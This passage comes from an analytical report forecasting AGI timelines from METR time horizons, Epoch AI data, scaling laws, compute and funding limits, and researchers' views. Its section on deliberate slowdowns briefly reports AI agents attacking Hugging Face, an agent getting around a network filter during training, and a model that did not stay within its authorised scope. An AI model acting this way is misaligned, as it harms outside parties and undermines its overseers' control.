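If growth is exponential, the doubling time is about 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The power law allowed growth faster or slower than exponential, but the fit gave no support to slower growth. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date. The data hardly changed the starting assumptions about that date, so METR's record gives almost no information about whether or when such a singularity would come.

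In the comments, a METR researcher objected that the post left out models from before 2024. He expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole period since 2019. The author then refitted the curves to all the data, and their scores were still close. But none of the smooth curves fit the older models well, because the trend bends around June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out.

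They also disagreed about the 80% horizon. The post put Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length. For a task chosen at random from those of a given length, it was about 5 minutes, because the unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. METR's figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the horizon should be based on a random task, but his model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the post had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty.

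This dispute also affects dates. If growth is exponential, the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 for typical tasks but not until October 2030 for random ones.

In their October 2026 paper, Nguyen and Fithian note that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so its method cannot have built in the exponential trend. But they also found that tasks get only slightly harder as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon grew tenfold, from 4 to 40 minutes, mostly within this range. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it grew 18-fold in less time, and every doubling required a larger gain in ability. On their difficulty scale, progress since late 2024 has therefore accelerated more than METR's chart suggests.

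### Did reasoning models change the trend?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used data from 2023 onwards to look for acceleration in four measures of performance: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index that combines several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line, meaning steady progress, to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, recorded the curve's errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. These errors show how well each curve predicts new data, which the errors that Ge and colleagues reported do not. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only major numbered releases, and reached the same broad conclusions with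 each.

Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best across the three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate.

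A single straight line best predicted progress on WeirdML. In this test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of trend hard to detect. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

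The label "reasoning models" also covers several changes. Over the same few months, companies began using more reinforcement learning, and models began using more computing power to answer each question. Researchers cannot separate the effects of these changes by their timing.

Epoch's study is good evidence that AI progress accelerated between 2023 and early 2026. It did not test whether progress will eventually reach a ceiling, because none of its eight curves was an S-curve and most could not represent a slowdown.

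A pair of straight lines implies that progress changed speed once and has been steady since, while a hyperbola implies that it keeps accelerating. The table shows how much this matters for when the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, starting from 16 hours in March 2026. The figures are illustrative, and a one-year horizon on METR's tasks is not the same as AGI.

| Assumption | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
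|---|---|
| Doubling time returns to 7 months | April 2030 |
| Doubling time stays at 4 months | July 2028 |
| Doubling time starts at 4 months and shortens by 10% each time | December 2027 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 200 hours | Never |

Progress may return to its slower pace if reasoning gave it only a temporary boost. *METR Time Horizons*, another LessWrong post, calculates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of companies' computing power and can no longer grow so quickly.

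The ECI shows no such slowdown up to September 2026. Epoch AI's scores for leading models were 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Scores rose by about 9, 12 and 16 points a year between these models, though the rates are rough because the models are hand-picked. Epoch's trend line rises by about 14 points a year from late 2024. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon, as they did when the index was new, this trend implies that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, the same as the estimate in the LessWrong reanalysis.

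Some company data suggest a second acceleration. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI. That is only slightly more than Epoch's 14 points, and the two figures cover different periods.

The evidence from Anthropic is stronger. Mowshowitz quotes METR's estimate of a 1.9-times speed-up there since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), though this covers only well-specified tasks at one company. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research, which would make it a different kind of acceleration from the one that came with reasoning models.

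### Benchmarks and real research work

METR lists ways in which its tasks differ from most jobs. The tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, few require saving a scarce resource, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He also objects that METR's human completion times come from a very small, biased sample of its peers.

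Bias in the measurements of how long tasks take humans would distort the level of AI progress more than its shape. If METR's testers were all twice as fast as ordinary professionals, every time horizon would be half as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem because AI performance on them may improve faster than performance on real work.

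Naam argues in his November 2026 essay that this is happening. He compares the 80% horizons implied by OpenAI's and Google's own data with those implied by benchmarks. METR's chart does not cover the newest models, so he converts their ECI scores into horizons. For the models in use at each company, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's data imply and 41 times as long as Google's data imply. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are too high by factors of 111 and 114.

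Naam also estimates that the best model on 1 September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his figure for OpenAI's agents (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his figure for Google's (about 9 minutes). These larger ratios compare each company's agents with the best model available anywhere, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairer comparison.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real research would lag by about five doublings, or 20 months at a doubling time of four months. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, citing the growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October, which was far slower than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

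OpenAI publishes success rates on its own research tasks, which allow a rough check. The table applies METR's formula to the March and October rates, assuming the shorter tasks take three hours and the longer ones six. The success rates are OpenAI's, but the two horizons and their doubling times are estimates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
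| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes and grows as slowly as he claims, but the 50% horizon grows nearly as fast as METR's. If these rates continued, OpenAI's agents would be able to complete half of all 40-hour research tasks in less than two years, but it would take 11 years before they could complete 80% of them. Two success rates a month are very little data for fitting any curve, and the 80% figures are especially uncertain because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

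The two horizons grow at different rates because success came to depend less on task length. In March the agents' success rate fell by almost half between the shorter and the longer tasks, while in October it fell by only a quarter. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If agents are unreliable at some kinds of work whatever the length, they reach 80% overall only on very short tasks. The LessWrong reanalysis found a similar effect when it calculated horizons for random tasks instead of typical ones.

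OpenAI cautions that its staff may also have given agents different tasks as the models improved. The success rates understate progress if staff handed over harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to choose tasks that suit the agents.

Naam lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the ECI may not be the right measure for his comparison. His conversion extends METR's horizons into a range where METR had few tasks, and small errors add up. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5 on the ECI. If the horizon doubles every 5 points, GPT-6 Astra's would be about 11 times as long as GPT-5's, but if it doubles every 6 points, it would be only about 7 times as long.

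Another objection is that Naam's results may not describe the best AI systems. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he criticises for publishing less than OpenAI, and Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR's finding of a speed-up at Anthropic does not resolve this, because it covers well-specified tasks and Naam's argument is about messy ones.

The third objection is that some real tasks may be impossible as set, for instance because the research idea doesn't work. This affects the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 59% of the possible ones to reach 50% overall, but 94% of them to reach 80%. If more than 20% were impossible at every length, no agent could have an 80% horizon, however capable.

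## What sustains AI progress, and what could slow it?

Scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year since late 2024, but the resources behind them have multiplied. Companies use about five times as much computing power each year to train their largest models. If inputs like this stop multiplying, the yearly gains will shrink, even if AI is still far from any limit on its capabilities. Extrapolating the capability trend therefore assumes that the inputs will keep multiplying.

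### The scaling law

Language models learn by predicting the next word in a text, and researchers call their average error at this task the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power law when models get more computing power, data or parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general form of the law:

L(C) = L∞ + A C^(−α)

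C is the computing power used in training, L∞ is the value below which the loss cannot fall, and A is a constant. The second term is the reducible error, and the exponent α determines how quickly it falls as computing power grows.

*Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains that the 2020 scaling law set no minimum above zero for the loss, so all of the loss counted as reducible. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the law's exponent as about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings of computing power, or about a million times as much.

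Later researchers added a floor, the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. Kaplan and colleagues had put most extra computing power into larger models, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Later studies also found higher exponents. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 and cite 0.154 from Hoffmann's study, so ten times the computing power cuts the loss above the floor by 19% to 30%. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage. If it is 2.9 and the floor is 1.9, a 19% cut in the part above the floor lowers the total by less than 7%.

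The law summarizes experiments over a limited range, and different setups give different slopes. It also describes prediction error rather than usefulness. Ord is neutral on whether the law will keep holding, but thinks adding chips could stop being worthwhile in practice even if it does.

### What slower growth would do

On the scales that forecasters use, capability has risen roughly with the logarithm of computing power. Each tenfold increase adds about the same number of index points or doublings of the time horizon. In a year when computing power grows by a factor g,

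gain from computing power = b × ln(g)

where b is a constant. The logarithm of 5 is 1.61 and the logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so a fall in growth from 5 times to 2 times a year cuts this contribution to 43%.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Contribution to progress, compared with 5 times |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 100% |
| 4 times | 86% |
| 3 times | 68% |
| 2.5 times | 57% |
| 2 times | 43% |
| 1.5 times | 25% |
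| None | 0% |

Better algorithms and data also contribute to progress. One of the main uncertainties in forecasting a slowdown is whether their contribution would shrink at the same time.

### Training runs and the money behind them

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. Most of this growth comes from spending. The cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year, and since 2023 a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year. Together, these two trends give growth of 5.2 times a year. If spending stopped growing, better chips alone would raise computing power about 1.5 times a year, which is about a quarter of the present growth rate on a logarithmic scale.

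Companies have also trained their models for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training times have grown about 1.4 times a year, and that runs of more than nine months make little economic sense because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems grows about 3.55 times a year between 2022 and 2026. Combined with longer runs, that gives growth in training compute of about 5 times a year. If runs stop getting longer and companies don't compensate with more chips, training compute would grow only about 3.55 times a year, and its contribution to AI progress would fall to 79% of its current level.

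The largest training runs have not always produced the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) finds that GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than 3 times GPT-4's training compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have meant 56 times.

OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less computing power. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, used to take about 100 times as much computing power as post-training, which teaches it to do tasks well. The new reasoning methods made post-training so effective that a model needed only about a tenth of the pre-training to perform equally well. Because post-training used so little computing power, OpenAI could increase it many times over with little effect on the total used for training.

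A company can use up this saving. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the computing power used for reasoning post-training was growing tenfold every four months. In September 2025 it expected that such growth could not last much more than a year, because tripling post-training would soon mean tripling the whole budget, so it expected GPT-6 to use more computing power than GPT-4.5. The case is good evidence that AI can improve for a couple of years while training computing power hardly grows, but this happened only because a new method made up the difference.

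Funding for AI may run short before methods for improving it do. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) that the four firms planned to invest 77% more than in the previous year. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that by the third quarter of 2026, these firms and Oracle would be investing more cash than their operations generate. They would then have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on savings.

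AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. At those rates, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and exceed 80% after five.

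For fourfold annual growth to continue after that, the industry would have to more than double its total AI investment every year. That investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled annually, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. It does not expect progress to stop abruptly around 2029, because even flat spending would keep adding chips for years.

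Construction times could slow growth sooner. Investors usually want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, and larger expansions take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates:

| Investment by one AI company | What it has to wait for | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
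| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds about a year. At the 2025 growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that until about 2035. Some builders are much faster, though. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the longer waits had not yet visibly slowed the largest projects.

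### Chips, electricity and data

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimated that by 2030 there would be enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10^29 arithmetic operations, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26. If the size of the largest run grew fivefold each year, it would reach the low estimate in late 2028, the central one in early 2030 and the high one in 2031.

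AI data centres draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. OpenAI's capacity was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, having tripled in each of the two previous years. If it kept tripling, OpenAI alone would need about 460 gigawatts at the end of 2030, close to the average electricity use of the whole United States. This growth therefore has to slow well before then. OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and if that means 12, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year. Computing power can grow somewhat faster than electricity use, since newer chips do more calculations per watt.

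The same 2024 study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and projected that this would grow by 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training. If computing power grows fivefold each year, and model size and data grow in equal proportion, training requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much data each year. A company that used 20 trillion words in 2025 (an invented figure) would reach 500 trillion in 2029, and tripling the available data would delay the shortage by less than a year and a half. Good text would run out sooner, because much of the web is poor. But companies can generate training data with AI, so this limit is less firm than the one on electricity.

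### Computing power at the time of use

Reasoning models use computing power to write intermediate steps for every request. Companies pay to train a model once, but they pay for running it, called inference, with every request. Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so the gains come with higher running costs.

Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning scales poorly. In OpenAI's launch chart for its o1 model, using 100 times more computing power for inference raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. He concludes that reinforcement learning needs a 10,000-fold increase in computing power to match the gain from a 100-fold increase for inference.

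In February 2026, Ord predicted that the boost from scaling, which has driven much of AI's progress since 2020, would roughly halve, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He saw room for the computing power used in reinforcement learning to grow tenfold before it matched pre-training, and tenfold again after that. At the pace of tenfold every four months, companies would use up that room in eight months. Reinforcement learning could then grow only as fast as their total computing power. Ord allows that a new way of using computing power could start another S-curve in time. He also warns that benchmarks may hide some of the slowdown, because companies focus reinforcement learning on the kinds of checkable tasks found in benchmarks.

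Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly, by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to score 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. If costs fell tenfold a year, a job that cost $50,000 when AI first managed it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI also considers the o1 chart weak evidence, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis and has probably improved its training methods since. But it admits that its own figures may overstate the fall in costs, because small, cheap models do especially well on benchmarks.

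Falling prices do more to widen access to a capability than to hasten its first appearance, and the first AGI could still be very expensive to run. Redwood Research's comparison of AI and human costs on METR's tasks bears more directly on when AGI arrives. It found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost at each leading model's 50% horizon had not risen from one model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon doubled about every three months. By contrast, Ord's earlier *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* found moderate evidence in METR's data that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

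Companies may also lack the chips to serve everyone who wants to use their models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Part of the gap can close without more chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Chips can't serve customers and train new models at the same time, so strong demand can slow research, although it also brings in money for more chips.

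### How fast do algorithms improve?

Better methods let a company reach the same performance with less computing power. Researchers express this gain as a multiplier A, so that a model trained with computing power C performs as well as one trained with A × C under the old methods. They call A × C effective compute. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated that A doubled every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is almost threefold growth a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates, including one of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

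Other estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a researcher gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but says his number might change from day to day. Most estimates rely on sparse public data about training, and some assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates 16 to 60 times, based on the least computing power that any model had needed to reach a given capability. A company can lower this number by training a small model on a stronger model's answers, but this doesn't extend what AI can do, so MIRI's estimate is a poor guide to when AGI will first arrive.

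The effect of a shortage of computing power depends on how fast algorithms improve. In the table's scenario, annual growth in computing power falls from 5x to 2x while algorithms keep improving at the same pace.

| Yearly growth in A | Algorithms' share of progress before the slowdown | Total progress after it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 32% | 61% of the earlier pace |
| 3 times | 41% | 66% |
| 10 times | 59% | 77% |

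### Do better algorithms depend on computing power?

If algorithms improve only when computing power grows, total progress would fall to 43% in every row of that table. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithmic progress and growth in computing power are closely linked. They removed improvements made since 2017 from a small transformer, the design behind most current language models, to measure how much computing power each had saved. Most had saved less than half. Together, the changes they tested, including the move to transformers, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9 at small scale, much less than the 21.7 they got by multiplying the separate savings.

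They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, at different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times to 29 times as the models improved. They extrapolated that, at 2023 levels of computing power, all the changes together reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. The move to transformers and the new balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of this reduction on a logarithmic scale. Much of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas may therefore have been a few old ideas becoming more valuable as computing power grew.

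This extrapolation is very long. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 operations, about 100,000 times less than the 2023 level. Capabilities have also improved recently with little growth in the computing power used for training, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily. Beren Millidge goes further in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he admits he lacks very detailed evidence. If he is right, a chip shortage would slow progress less, because companies could keep improving their data.

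*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of the link:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is the computing power used for training. If A and T are both 100, a tenfold improvement in algorithms achieves nothing until T also grows. But the same paper notes that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scales because computing power was growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for methods that work better at a fixed scale.

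Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what the link would mean for METR's trend. They assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which need computing power too. In simplified form,

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

growth of A = r × growth of E

where E is the computing power for experiments. If C and E both grow at rate g, the horizon grows at γ(1 + r)g. Halving g therefore halves the growth of the horizon. They estimate γ at about 0.45, so doubling training computing power with the same algorithms lengthens the horizon by about 37%. To test this relationship, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and a straight line on logarithmic axes fitted well, with slight flattening at the top.

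Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending plans, under which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. AI would then be able to do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than on the simple trend. The slowdown delays later milestones more. For example, if growth halves in two years, a milestone due in one year is not delayed, one due in three years comes a year late, and one due in five years comes three years late. When they allowed for the flattening, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

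The model assumes that researchers, whether human or AI, are never the bottleneck, so it rules out runaway progress from AI that improves its own software. In an alternative version that includes human researchers, halving the growth of computing power cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A bigger problem is that horizons have doubled about every four months since 2024, faster than the paper's seven-month trend, while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. The model cannot explain this acceleration, so horizons probably depend less strictly on computing power than it assumes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR expected a milder effect, in which limits on computing power would slow horizon growth somewhat and more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

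### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies can also slow progress deliberately. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

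In September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models, after an agent got around a network filter during training (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

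If a pause stops all progress, it delays every later milestone by its own length. At a doubling time of four months, a two-week pause leaves the horizon about 8% shorter than it would have been, and a six-month pause leaves it 65% shorter. The lasting delay may be smaller, because research and data-centre construction can continue during the pause, so a company may catch up afterwards. A pause at one company delays the first AGI only if its rivals don't get there sooner. Withholding a finished model such as GPT-6.1 Astra slows the improvement seen in public models, but the company may already have the more capable system in-house.

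## How do breakthroughs not yet made change the expected date?

More chips, data and money will lead to AGI only if methods like today's can reach it. If they can't, the date also depends on when researchers find what is missing. Leading researchers disagree about whether anything is missing, and the answer can move a forecast by more than a decade.

### The case that current methods are enough

On this view, companies will reach AGI by making models larger, training them on more tasks and fixing their weaknesses one at a time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues from existing trends that AI systems will become much more capable in the coming years and could eventually design their own successors, though it does not call this inevitable.

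According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks a lack of intelligence no longer holds AI back. He points to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 began solving the hardest problems in the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. Those problems demand more ability than most engineers and managers need at work. He concludes that models mainly lacked context, practical skills and knowledge of particular fields, which companies have since been supplying.

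His argument assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for machines. But a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no computer could fold a shirt.

Engineers may also be able to work around a weakness without removing it. A model that can't learn permanently from a day's work can write notes and reread them the next day, and its maker can train a new version every few months. These workarounds may be enough for some jobs but not others.

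Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, believes AGI may need no further breakthroughs. According to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, he said people might one day date AGI to about the time of GPT-6 Astra. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

### The case that something is missing

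Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in Paris in September 2026 that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that in a talk in Seoul a month later, he granted that the models are very good at programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, but said that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. He also said there that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

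LeCun wants to build world models, which learn how their surroundings behave and predict the results of possible actions. His design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, turns a scene into a compact description and learns to predict later descriptions instead of every pixel. This lets it omit unpredictable details, such as the fluttering of leaves.

He also compares amounts of data, and Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives his figures. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 100 terabytes through the eyes. This comparison is weak evidence that text is insufficient for human-level intelligence. Successive images are nearly identical, so the byte count overstates what a child can learn from them, and people born blind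 also develop human-level intelligence.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, has one main objection, which is that models generalise far worse than people. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) summarises a November 2025 interview in which he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said more scaling would still help but was unlikely to repeat the fundamental leaps of the past decade, so the field was returning to research. He compared models to a student who wins programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice but may be a worse programmer than a gifted student who practised for 100. He also expected AI that learns as well as a human in 5 to 20 years.

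Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, accepts that AI still lacks important abilities but expects AGI soon. In April 2026 he named continuous learning from experience, memory and consistent reasoning as problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had said AGI could be five to ten years away. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that by October 2026 he expected AGI, which he defined as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, in two to three years. The midpoint of his forecast moved from about mid-2033 to early 2029 in ten months, although news outlets disagree about some of his earlier dates.

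Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has changed his mind even more visibly. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models could not learn continually or use computers well. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) recounts that he dismissed much AI-written code as "slop" in that interview, but wrote in December that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to work on using Claude to speed up pre-training research. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that by October he was describing AI agents that do years of expert work in weeks, and "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". He did not give a new date for AGI in any of these later remarks.

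The best-known survey on the question is in the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). Of the 475 people surveyed, mostly academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the survey came before most of the progress with reasoning models, and respondents may have disagreed about whether such models were a "current approach" or a new one. Karpathy's change of mind also suggests that answers from early 2025 may be out of date.

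### Which barriers have fallen?

AI has quickly overcome some predicted barriers. In January 2022 LeCun said on a podcast that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. A year later, GPT-4 could answer questions like this.

LeCun also argued in 2023 that language models could not produce long, correct answers because their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

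(1 − e)^n

If a model makes an average of one error per 1,000 tokens and never corrects any, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer only 0.005% of the time. Reasoning models largely avoid this drop in accuracy because they can notice and correct their mistakes.

Original research looked like another barrier. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 477* that AI is beginning to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. On 21 November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Raj wrote two days later that mathematicians were still examining the proof. Mowshowitz (2026) already treats the proof as a success in *AI #196* and reports that Anthropic has shortened the version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, from 17.4 million lines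 to 76,000. If the proof stands, it is strong evidence against any barrier to original mathematics, but weaker evidence about whether AI can learn a job or handle physical objects.

The lack of continual learning is still a barrier in the leading public models. What they learn in training stays fixed, and they lose new information when a conversation ends unless other software saves it. In August 2026 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* described rumours that Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had built a model that updates itself as it reads. The evidence was hints from an investor and from early users of an anonymous model, which is too weak to conclude that this barrier has been overcome.

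Robots and fully self-driving cars also still fall short of LeCun's standard. Whether this delays AGI depends on how we define AGI. An AI could do nearly all cognitive work without being able to fold laundry, but it could hardly replace an experienced lawyer if it never learned from its cases.

Hassabis has proposed testing scientific originality by training an AI only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). In the version reported by Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), the AI has knowledge up to 1901 and must reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. The result of either test would be hard to interpret, because far less text exists from before 1911 than current models train on, and a failure might only show that the model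 had too little data.

### Waiting for several breakthroughs

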